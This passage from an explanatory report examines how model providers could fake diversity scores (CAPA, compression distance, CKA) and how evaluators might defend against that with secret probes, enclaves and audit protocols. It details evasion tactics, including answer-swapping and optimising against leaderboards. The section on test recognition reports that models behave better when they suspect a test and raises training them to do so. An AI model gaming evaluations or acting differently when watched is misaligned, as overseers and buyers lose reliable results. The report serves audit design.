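Suppose model A's provider makes the edits and model B stays unchanged. At the start, there are 50 probes that both models fail, and they give the same wrong answer on 40 of them. CAPA, the chance-adjusted agreement score, is about 0.41.

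The provider first replaces A's 40 identical wrong answers with different wrong answers. The models now agree only on the 850 probes that both get right. Their accuracies haven't changed, so neither has the expected agreement:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{0.85 - 0.8133}{1 - 0.8133} \approx 0.20.$$

The provider has halved the score by changing 4% of its answers. Model B is no better as a backup than before, since it still fails on 50 of the 100 probes that A fails.

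Alternatively, the provider corrects all 50 shared failures. A's accuracy rises to 95%, and the models again agree on 850 probes. Independent models with accuracies of 95% and 90% would agree slightly more often than that, so CAPA falls below zero:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{0.85 - 0.8567}{1 - 0.8567} \approx -0.05.$$

Each model now succeeds on every test question that the other fails, but on any other questions of the same kind, each model still shares half of its failures with the other, and CAPA is still 0.41.

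| Edit to model A's answers | A's errors | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Error agreement | Error consistency | CAPA, hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Swap 23 identical wrong answers | 100 | 50 | 17 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Swap all 40 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Correct 45 shared failures | 55 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
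| Correct all 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | undefined | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Correct all 50, then fail 50 that B gets right | 100 | 0 | 0 | undefined | −0.11 | −0.07 |

The crudest edits are easy to detect. If two models chose at random among the wrong options, the chance that they would never choose the same one on 50 shared failures would be less than one in 500 million. A cautious provider would therefore stop after 23 swaps, leaving about as many identical answers as chance predicts. It would also leave about five shared failures uncorrected, roughly the number expected from independent models with these accuracies.

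Error consistency doesn't change when the provider swaps one wrong answer for another, so an evaluator who reports it alongside CAPA would see that the models still fail on the same probes. It doesn't protect against corrected answers. The last row is the hardest case to detect, because the provider also makes A fail 50 probes that it could have answered correctly. Accuracy stays at 90%, so nothing looks unusual unless someone compares the two models on other questions.

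Measures designed to detect shared failure have the same weakness. Swapping the 40 answers lowers the raw score used in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* from 0.27 to zero, although the models fail together as often as before. Tieman and Markou, who wrote the paper, acknowledge that their measure mixes how often two models fail together with how often they pick the same wrong answer.

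A provider can lower CAPA without knowing every probe. If it recognises only half of them and replaces 20 identical answers, CAPA falls to 0.30, which might be enough to pass a threshold. Ordinary cheating on accuracy also makes a model look independent. If A's provider corrects all 100 of the model's errors, the models' agreement equals the expected agreement in the formula, and CAPA is zero.

### Different wording, same failures

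Some measures of diversity compare how models write instead of which questions they get wrong. Evaluators can apply them to open-ended answers without an answer key. A provider could raise its score on such a measure by instructing its model to write longer answers, use headings or put the conclusion last. The model could still make the same mistakes as another provider's model, such as recommending the same wrong drug dose.

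Tieman and Markou tested whether two such measures are related to shared failures. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models and collected 50 responses per prompt from each model, about 190,000 in total. For every pair of models, they measured semantic distance, or how much the responses differ in meaning, using a small language model that turns text into lists of numbers.

Their other measure relies on file compression. If $C(x)$ is the length of text $x$ after compression, and $xy$ is the two texts joined together, the normalised compression distance is

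$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

When two texts share many patterns, they take little more space compressed together than one does alone, and the distance between them is small. But this raw distance also depends on which characters the texts contain. To isolate the effect of the text's order, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response 20 times, measured the distances between the shuffled texts, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances didn't predict.

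They then compared both distances with the models' correlated failures on ten families of benchmarks, using separate questions that the models answered five times each. After adjustment for chance, correlated failure barely changed across bands of semantic distance, from 0.141 for the closest pairs to 0.139 for the most distant. It fell from 0.167 to 0.086 across bands of the order-based compression distance.

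Even when nobody is trying to cheat, a buyer learns little about two models' shared failures from knowing that their outputs differ. Raw compression distance could mislead a buyer, because pairs that were further apart had slightly more correlated failures (a rank correlation of 0.10 after adjusting for accuracy). The relationship reversed only after the shuffling step.

The order-based measure is more promising, but it is only weakly related to correlated failure. After adjusting for accuracy and semantic distance, the rank correlation between the two averaged −0.22. It was negative on all ten benchmark families, though the 95% interval excluded zero on only four. The result also depends on how the analysis adjusts for accuracy. Before the adjustment for semantic distance, the correlation was −0.14 with a rank-based adjustment for accuracy but only −0.03 with a simple linear one. Tieman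 and Markou argue that the data support the rank-based adjustment.

This association was found among models that nobody had altered to score well on the measure. Tieman and Markou call their evidence "pairwise and observational" and leave open whether choosing distant models makes a group of models more reliable. They also say the distance can reflect prompting and sampling settings as well as the model itself. That suggests a provider could increase the distance by giving its model new writing instructions, and there is no particular reason to expect this to change the model's mistakes. No one appears to have tested this, but an evaluator could do so with little effort by giving one model several writing styles and measuring whether its failures change along with its distance from other models.

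### Scores from inside the model

Differences in models' activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes an input, are weak evidence of different failures to begin with. Models that behave alike can still differ internally, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. An evaluator therefore can't rely on comparing activations to avoid all these tricks.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a popular measure of this kind. The evaluator gives both networks the same inputs and records the activations at one layer of each, in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input and each column centred on zero. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ show how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs. Linear CKA compares these two patterns:

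$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KK)\,\operatorname{tr}(LL)}}.$$

It is 1 for identical activations and 0 when the patterns have nothing in common. Rotating all the activations or rescaling them equally does not change it.

Moving some of the activations and leaving the rest in place makes a large difference, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved. Take a copy of a network's activations, leave a share $\rho$ of the points where they are (at most half), and move the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

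$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x \rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{d}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the points that stayed, $\overline{\lVert x \rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the points, and $d$ is the effective number of dimensions the activations occupy. The last two factors together are usually small, so the first one dominates. Moving a single point far enough has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, because shifting every point equally doesn't change CKA. With 10,000 inputs and only one point moved, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is about 0.0001, and two nearly identical sets of activations look almost unrelated.

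None of this has to affect the output. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift, that layer computes the same result as before. Davari and colleagues showed a similar effect on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They moved the activations for one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to near zero, but a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy.

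They also retrained the network to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted between its own layers, while training it to keep its outputs the same. Driving the scores down for all layers lowered its accuracy from 85.9% to 85.4%, and driving them up lowered it by about as much. They also made the grid of layer-by-layer scores look like a Christmas tree, with 85.5% accuracy, and a goblin, with 85.3%.

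The retrained models were small image networks, and the retraining changed similarity between layers of one network, whereas a diversity test compares two providers' models. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that some pairs of separate networks compute exactly the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero. Rescaled, duplicated or redundant internal features can cause such mismatches, and the paper defines a corrected version of CKA that removes these differences before measuring similarity. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), a variant of CKA sometimes gave considerably different results from a more direct test, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another and checks how well the combination works.

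Hiding the probes may not help here. Davari and colleagues retrained their network on one set of images and measured the altered scores on another, so the manipulation worked on images the network hadn't been retrained on. A provider could do the same without knowing the probes. An outside evaluator would also usually depend on the provider for a commercial model's activations. Representational scores are therefore a poor basis for claiming that models are diverse unless the evaluator can run the model independently, and even then they need to be backed by a comparison of actual failures.

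### Testing many versions and publishing one

A provider that can't see the probes may still be able to try several versions of its model and publish the most favourable result. This has happened on Chatbot Arena, an important leaderboard, although its scores measure popularity with users. People enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

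"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena let a few providers test many versions of their models privately and didn't require them to publish every score. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. They also submitted private versions of Cohere's models to measure the advantage, and concluded that picking the best of several versions raises a provider's score.

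Singh and colleagues also report that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. This problem could matter more for diversity. If a diversity test had the same gap, a provider could submit a version built to differ from its rival's model and sell another. The published score might be accurate for the version tested but provide no information about the one sold.

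The leaderboard also gave providers a large supply of test material. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. When they raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A provider can thus gain from knowing what kind of questions to expect, even if it never sees the exact questions.

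When a test measures diversity, it is harder to tell whether that kind of preparation is gaming. If a provider trains its model to succeed on a whole class of questions where its rival fails, and customers ask questions of that class, the diversity is real. The training is gaming if the model improves only on questions written in the style of the test.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each provider to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. A diversity test could adopt both rules. They would prevent a provider from quietly discarding unfavourable results, but the provider could still use its own questions to compare its versions with a rival's model before submitting any.

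### Whether providers have a reason to do this

Providers currently have little reason to fake diversity. They compete mainly on capability and price, and being different from a rival is a weak selling point for a model that is also less accurate. There is no standing diversity test, so providers have no diversity score to improve. A provider willing to cheat would gain more from raising its accuracy, and being caught altering its answers would damage its reputation for little benefit.

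That would change if contracts or certificates depended on diversity. Suppose a hospital may buy a second diagnostic model only if its CAPA with the first is below 0.3. A provider whose model scores 0.41 would lose the sale, but in the running example it could get under the limit by swapping 21 answers. A company that sells both models could edit either one. A company that resells a lightly modified version of someone else's model would have the most to hide. Nobody disguised the match between the two near-identical models that Kim and colleagues found, whatever its cause. Swapping some 1,240 answers would have brought the pair down to the average error agreement on that leaderboard.

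South Korea's government made public support depend on a form of independence when it required each model in its competition to develop national AI models to be original. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the science ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for failing that requirement. Naver had used an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen model. An encoder converts inputs into a form the model can process. Asia Business Daily reports that Naver had left the encoder's weights unchanged, although the rules required entrants to reset the weights of any open-source component and retrain them on their own data. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and had made only minimal use of Qwen's, but the government didn't consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun.

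On 1 January 2026, the head of a rival start-up accused another entrant, Upstage, of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, citing a 96.8% similarity between some of the models' internal parameters. Upstage denied improperly using another model's code, and according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the dispute was resolved within days. Digital Today reported that the accusation drew extra attention because the competition's first results were due.

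A similar dispute arose in China in July 2025, when a group called HonestAGI claimed that one of Huawei's Pangu models showed an "extraordinary correlation" with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day and said it had developed the model independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Huawei had an interest in the answer because it is a symbol of China's resilience to American sanctions, according to *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

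All three disputes were about where a model came from. A model can fully satisfy the Korean rule and still fail on the same inputs as its rivals. But the disputes do show that companies care about appearing independent when money or national prestige depends on it.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a provider altering its model's answers, writing style or internal activations to make its failures look less like a rival's. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since hardly anyone measures diversity on both known and fresh probes, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change an accuracy score. The better explanation for the lack of cases is probably that providers have no motive yet, but they will have one once a buyer or regulator starts to reward diversity.

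## Keeping probes secret from model providers

A provider can only prepare answers to questions it knows or can guess, so an evaluator's obvious defence is to keep its probes secret. An evaluator that claims secrecy should state what it hides, from whom and until when.

The questions are the most important thing to hide, because a provider that has never seen a question can't store an answer to it. Hiding only the correct answers does much less, because a provider could work them out or take the answer that most leading models give. The evaluator can also hide which rival models it will use in the comparison, but this gives little protection on questions where all the likely rivals make the same mistake.

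The people who write the questions, the people who grade the answers and every other provider in the comparison may also have copies. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons, an industry consortium, limited access to the prompts for its AILuminate safety test. The companies that supplied the prompts worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and few members of MLCommons' own working groups saw the prompts.

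Secrecy is also temporary. AILuminate has a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed, and a prompt no longer qualifies after its first use. Some methods disclose the questions before the test and hide only which ones will count.

### What a provider learns from a test

The provider of a commercial model usually runs the computers that receive the questions sent to it. Trask and colleagues point out that an evaluator who uses the provider's ordinary interface hands over the prompts in readable form. The provider can log them, work out better answers and train its next model on them. It may also train on them by accident, if the logs end up in a large collection of training text.

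The first test on a new set of probes is the safest, since the model has already answered by the time the provider can study the questions. But a provider that suspects a test could still fake diversity by forwarding each question to a rival's model and then giving a different answer. This would be slow and would make the provider's answers somewhat less accurate, but it would work even on questions that nobody had asked before.

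A diversity test exposes its probes more widely than an accuracy test does, because the evaluator has to send the same questions to at least two companies. The evaluator relies on every company not to train on the questions, because if even one did, later tests would hide failures that its model shares with the others.

### How Meta cleaned up the searches that regulators used

A reported case from outside AI testing shows what a company can do once it knows how a regulator checks its work. Reuters (2025) obtained internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, about its response to large numbers of scam advertisements in Japan. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of all its advertisers. It also realised that Japanese regulators were judging its progress by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements.

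Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and in the last four days of the effort they found none. A prominent legislator said fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

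Meta told Reuters that the deletions were not misleading, because the advertisements disappeared from its platforms as well as from the library. Each deletion did remove a real scam, but the searches had been useful as a rough sample of all the scams on the platforms, and they stopped being one when Meta focused on deleting the scams they returned. Known probes stop being a useful sample of a model's failures in the same way when a provider corrects the model's answers to them and leaves its other failures alone.

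Meta could guess at regulators' searches without having a list of them. The documents describe keywords popular with the library's Japanese users in general, and Meta later compiled a list for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for". A model provider could similarly guess an evaluator's new probes if they closely resemble the old ones.

### Contracts, anonymous accounts and decoys

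The usual protection is a contract in which the provider promises not to log the evaluator's questions. According to Google DeepMind's researchers in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), such agreements have long kept outside test prompts confidential. A contract is cheap and gives the evaluator a legal remedy, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the provider has kept its promise. A diversity test needs a contract with every provider, and each contract tells the provider which account belongs to the evaluator, so a dishonest provider could send that account's questions to a specially prepared model.

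Buying access anonymously avoids that problem, because the evaluator gets the model that customers use instead of a version built for the test. However, the provider still receives the questions and may keep them under its normal terms. A sudden run of a thousand exam questions also doesn't look like normal customer use. The evaluator could spread the questions over many accounts and several weeks, but the provider might update the model partway through the test.

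Decoys are extra questions that the evaluator asks but doesn't score. A provider that wants to alter its answers to the real probes, but can't tell them from decoys, has to alter its answers to both. This gives the evaluator more chances to notice the changes. Decoys work only if they look like the probes, and convincing ones take a lot of effort to write. The provider may have a record of all the decoys after the test.

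### Hiding which answers count

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) combines decoys with cryptography in a protocol called R²esPIR. The protocol is designed for fairness audits, in which a regulator checks whether a model treats two groups of people alike. The regulator compares the share of each group that receives a favourable decision, such as a loan, and the provider passes if the gap is within an agreed tolerance.

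1. The evaluator and the provider agree on a large set of questions, called the candidate set.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and arranges the answers in a grid. It sends the evaluator a digest, a short code that commits it to these answers without revealing them.
3. The evaluator privately draws a random sample of the questions. For each one it sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a 1 for the column of the grid that holds the answer and a 0 for every other column. The provider can't read the list, so it doesn't know which column the evaluator wants.
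4. The provider multiplies the grid by the encrypted list. The zeros cancel the other columns, and the evaluator decrypts what is left.
5. The evaluator uses the digest to check that the provider hasn't changed any answers since step 2, and calculates the gap from its sample.

Cryptographers call steps 3 and 4 private information retrieval. With one gibibyte of stored answers, a query takes only about 0.12 seconds and uses less than a megabyte of traffic. Running the model on encrypted questions would also hide the questions, but it is far slower.

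If the provider were willing to show the evaluator every answer, decoys alone would hide the sample as well as the cryptography does, because the evaluator could ask all the questions and privately choose which to score. The cryptography helps when the provider wants to reveal no more answers than a normal audit would.

To see what the hiding achieves, suppose first that the provider knows the audit questions. Let $d$ be the true gap, $\varepsilon$ the tolerance and $n_{\min}$ the number of questions about the smaller group. Each altered answer can shrink the gap by at most $1/n_{\min}$, so the provider has to alter at least

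$$m_{\text{known}} = (|d| - \varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

answers. With 400 questions split equally between the groups and a gap 0.01 above the tolerance, this comes to $0.01 \times 200 = 2$.

If the evaluator draws the sample secretly, the provider has to alter answers across the whole candidate set, and it needs a margin in case the sample turns out badly. Godinot and colleagues prove that the provider will pass with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it makes the most effective changes and their number is

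$$m_{\text{hidden}} = \left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min},$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. For a balanced candidate set of 2,000 and a 95% chance of passing, the margin is 0.209, and the provider needs $0.219 \times 1{,}000$, or about 220 changes.

More changes give the evaluator a better chance of catching one. It does this with verification probes, for which it already knows the model's true answer. If the provider alters a share $m/n$ of all its answers, and each of $k$ verification probes goes unrecognised with probability $q$, the evaluator catches at least one altered answer with probability

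$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

With five verification probes and $q = 0.8$, this is about 2% for two changes in 400 and 37% for 220 changes in 2,000.

That comparison is too favourable to the protocol, because 220 changes are enough for the provider to pass, but fewer may also be enough. The next table adds some strategies that need fewer changes. Their chances of passing come from a normal approximation that assumes about half of each group gets a favourable decision.

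| What the provider does | Answers altered | Share altered | Chance of passing | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 questions | 2 | 0.5% | 100% | 2% |
| Sample hidden, alters nothing | 0 | 0% | about 40% | 0% |
| Sample hidden, accepts even odds | 10 | 0.5% | about 50% | 2% |
| Sample hidden, wants 95% | about 84 | 4.2% | about 95% | 16% |
| Sample hidden, wants the proven guarantee | 220 | 11% | at least 95% | 37% |

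A random sample of 400 is too noisy to detect an excess of 0.01 reliably, so a provider could do nothing and still pass about 40% of the time. A provider that can retake the audit after failing would be better off cheating only a little. Godinot and colleagues also give a tighter formula that accounts for the sample being a fifth of the candidate set, which lowers the guaranteed figure from 220 to 198. Both figures require a tolerance of roughly 0.2 or more, because the provider can't gain a margin by pushing the gap below zero.

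This limit affects the paper's own experiments, which use data on credit-card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech. The simulated provider hides half of its unfairness and wants an 80% chance of passing. Judging by the published figures, the tolerance was too small for the guarantee in all seven settings, and the number of changed answers is the number needed to remove the whole gap. The share of altered answers therefore doubles, and the chance of detection at most doubles. With 50 verification probes, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% for race in the reoffending data. In the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidate set, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

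### What changes when the score compares two models

Godinot and colleagues say that their method extends to any score for which one can work out how far a single altered answer moves it. CAPA, the chance-adjusted measure of agreement between two models, meets this condition. If a provider swaps one wrong answer for another, accuracy stays the same, and the score on $n$ probes falls by

$$\frac{1}{n\,(1 - c_{\text{exp}})},$$

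where $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models. On 400 probes, one swap lowers CAPA by 0.013 if both models are 90% accurate and by 0.063 if both are 98% accurate. The best models are therefore the easiest to disguise, provided they still have some identical wrong answers to swap.

In the running example, the two models have a CAPA of 0.41 and the buyer will accept at most 0.3. If provider A knows the 400 probes, it needs 9 swaps to meet that limit. If the evaluator secretly draws the 400 probes from a candidate set of 2,000, A needs about 42 swaps for an even chance of meeting it and about 66 for a 95% chance, again by a normal approximation. The share of answers A must alter rises from 2.3% of the known probes to 3.3% of the candidates for a 95% chance. This is a much smaller increase than in the fairness example because A had far more to hide.

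The choice of verification probes matters much more. A provider that swaps wrong answers will change its answers only on probes where the two models give the same wrong answer, so an evaluator who knows both models' usual answers can choose verification probes from only that group.

| Five verification probes, $q = 0.8$ | Provider knows the 400 probes | Sample hidden in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 9% | 13% |
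| Drawn from identical shared failures | 95% | over 99% |

The evaluator would have to leave these hand-picked probes out of the score, since they would make the models look far too similar. It would also need to collect the models' usual answers anonymously before revealing the candidate set. Otherwise the provider could also store the altered answers in its public service, where they would affect hardly anyone but the evaluator, and the two sets of answers would match. Because a language model's answers can vary between attempts, the evaluator should use only verification probes with stable answers. Even then, a mismatch might mean the provider has updated its model.

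When the two models come from different providers, provider A can put all 2,000 questions to B's public service before committing to its own answers, because the candidate set isn't secret. The protocol has no defence against this, and it doesn't help if one company sells both models. It also exposes all 2,000 questions to score 400, so the evaluator can't reuse any of them as secret probes.

### What no audit can rule out

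Some limits apply however well the evaluator hides its questions. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied evaluators who judge a provider's honesty by comparing its answers with those they would expect from a reasonable model. They proved that this method fails if the provider knows the evaluator's expectations. At least one model that the evaluator would find believable must also be fair, or the audit would be pointless. A provider that knows what the evaluator finds believable can give that model's answers.

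Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then let the evaluator keep its expectations private, as a labelled dataset. The evaluator accuses the provider of cheating if the provider's answers contain more errors than a good model should make. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, providers could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions, the gap that a provider could hide shrank to nothing on one task, recognising whether a person is smiling. Honest models are all good at that task, so even a few extra errors look suspicious. On the other tasks, providers could still hide some gap at every audit size.

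Such a check only counts errors, so it would miss one wrong answer being swapped for another. A diversity test depends on each model's answers, which can't be worked out from the correct answers.

Even if a provider answers a test honestly, the results can go out of date when it changes the model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a provider that answers truthfully during an audit, then switches to a model that gives the same answers to the audited questions but may differ elsewhere. They proved that if the provider's type of model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing questions protects the evaluator better than picking them at random, because the answer to one question places no restriction on the answers to the rest. The theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions and fairness gaps, but large neural networks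 are about as flexible as it assumes, and the reasoning also applies to comparisons of two models. An evaluator worried about later changes therefore has to test again with new probes.

### Sealed computing and the double-blind pilot

Sealed computing is the only one of these methods that can hide the questions themselves while the model answers them. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. The chip also contains a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the enclave's software, a step called attestation. Outsiders can compare this fingerprint with that of software they have inspected, and send their data only if the two match.

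In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Two pilots tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an AI-auditing non-profit, used reserve prompts from AILuminate about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the process. An earlier trial in 2024 used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

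Trask and colleagues, who include staff from all the partner organisations, explain the procedure. One party starts an enclave in a commercial data centre, and both check its fingerprint. Google loads the model and the evaluator loads the prompts, each through an encrypted connection. Each side can review the other's code before approving the run. If a company keeps part of its code private, software can check that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The parties agree beforehand who gets the results, and they shut the enclave down afterwards.

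Google's staff saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators never saw the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to the AILuminate prompts. This is encouraging for diversity testing, which needs each model's answer to each question, not just overall scores. According to the paper, the computing overhead is under 5%, and legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. The paper doesn't report the model's scores or the number of prompts.

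The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Gemini runs on proprietary code that the project couldn't replace with open-source parts, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code for the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the system to check that its fingerprint matches. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

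An enclave is meant to protect its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. In the pilots, the cloud company also owned the model under test. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in Google and plan to revisit it. An evaluator could reduce the problem by using a different company's data centre, if the provider were willing to put its model there. The pilots show that two organisations will entrust real secrets to such a system, but not that it would withstand a determined provider, since nobody reports having tried to break it.

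A diversity test would need every provider in the comparison to take part. The evaluator could run the same probes in a separate enclave for each model and compare the answers. An enclave that can't send data out would also stop a provider from forwarding the questions to a rival's model. The evaluator would still have to establish that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Services that already run in enclaves might make this easier. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes, in a form outsiders can verify, which versions of the model, supporting software and standing instructions it has approved.

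### Models that recognise a test

Even if probes are kept perfectly secret, the model still reads every question and may recognize it as a test. Experiments in 2025 found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much more often than chance. In 2025 and 2026, developers also reported that models wrote in their reasoning that a situation was probably a test, and sometimes behaved better in those cases. The models had not seen these particular tests before, but picked up on features such as an artificial scenario, a neat set of answer options or a request that no real customer would make.

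Instead of storing answers to known probes, a dishonest provider could use the same features to train its model to answer differently whenever a question looks like part of an exam. Sealed computing wouldn't prevent this, because the trained behaviour is part of the model that the provider loads into the enclave.

Models that recognise a diversity test can distort its results even if every provider is honest. The effect is probably small for factual questions, since noticing a test doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. It could be large for probes about conduct, such as whether a model will take a dangerous shortcut to finish a task. Two models that would both take the shortcut in ordinary use might both avoid it under test, and the evaluator would miss a shared failure. If only one of them recognised the test, the evaluator would record a difference that doesn't appear in ordinary use.

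No one appears to have measured how much the similarity between two models changes when they recognize a test. An evaluator could get a first estimate by giving both models the same problems twice, once as exam questions and once as typical customer messages, with the necessary facts scattered through an email or a spreadsheet. If the models share more failures on the customer version, and the evaluator can rule out that the messier format is simply harder, then the exam version understates how many failures they share.

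## Score feedback, leakage and the replacement of probes

A pool of secret probes becomes less secret with use. The questions can leak through providers' logs, though contracts and sealed computing reduce this risk. Providers also learn something about the probes from how their published scores change between model versions, even if they never read a probe.

### Picking the luckiest version

Suppose a provider has ten versions of a model, all equally similar to a rival's model. Their similarity scores will still differ, because a test covers a limited number of probes. If the scores vary independently and roughly follow a normal curve, the lowest of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard errors below the true value. In the running example, two models with 90% accuracy have a CAPA of 0.41, and the standard error on 1,000 probes is about 0.043. A provider that publishes only its lowest score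 can therefore expect to report about 0.34.

The next table gives the chance that at least one version meets a buyer's limit of 0.3, although every version has a true CAPA of 0.41.

| Versions tried | 400 probes | 1,000 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 42% | 5% |
| 100 | over 99% | 42% |

With 4,000 probes, even 100 versions would have almost no chance. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because the evaluator compares all versions with the same rival on the same probes, so their scores share some random error. If half the variance in the scores is common to all ten versions, the expected gain falls from 1.54 to 1.09 standard errors.

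### Using each score to design the next version

A provider can gain much more if it uses each score to build the next version. For $k$ versions fixed in advance and $n$ probes, the largest error in a measured accuracy grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. Mania and colleagues note that it can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$ when each version depends on earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that achieves this faster growth. Their setting is Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants can see the test questions but not the correct answers, and a public leaderboard shows how well each submission did on part of the test. For yes-or-no questions, the attack has three steps:

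1. Submit many files of random answers.
2. Keep the files that score better than 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept files give.

Each kept file agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 scored questions and 1,000 random files, the final submission would score about 61%, by a normal approximation. On questions that the leaderboard doesn't score, it would be right only half the time.

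A provider could attack a diversity test in a similar way if it had logged the questions but didn't know which were decoys. It would change a random set of answers in each version, keep the versions whose similarity score fell, and look for the changes they had in common. This would take many attempts, so limiting them is a good defence.

It is less clear how much damage repeated testing does in practice. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes critics' view that researchers gradually overfit to public tests. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle decides the final ranking on separate data that it uses only once, so participants who overfit to the public leaderboard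 hurt their chances. A provider that needs only a good published score lacks this incentive to avoid overfitting.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ and handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
2. If it is lower than the best published error rate by more than $\eta$, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
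3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

A participant can improve its published error rate only about $1/\eta$ times, so most submissions reveal only that they weren't much better than its previous best. The worst-case error grows as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, far more slowly with the number of submissions $k$ than $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can achieve a worst-case error below about $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

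A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so one version of the Ladder calculates the step from the data. It compares the new submission with the previous best question by question, takes the standard deviation $s$ of the differences, and requires an improvement of at least $s/\sqrt{n}$. When 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition were rerun with this version, two of the top ten changed places in the final ranking and three in the public one. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the rerun mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already accurate.

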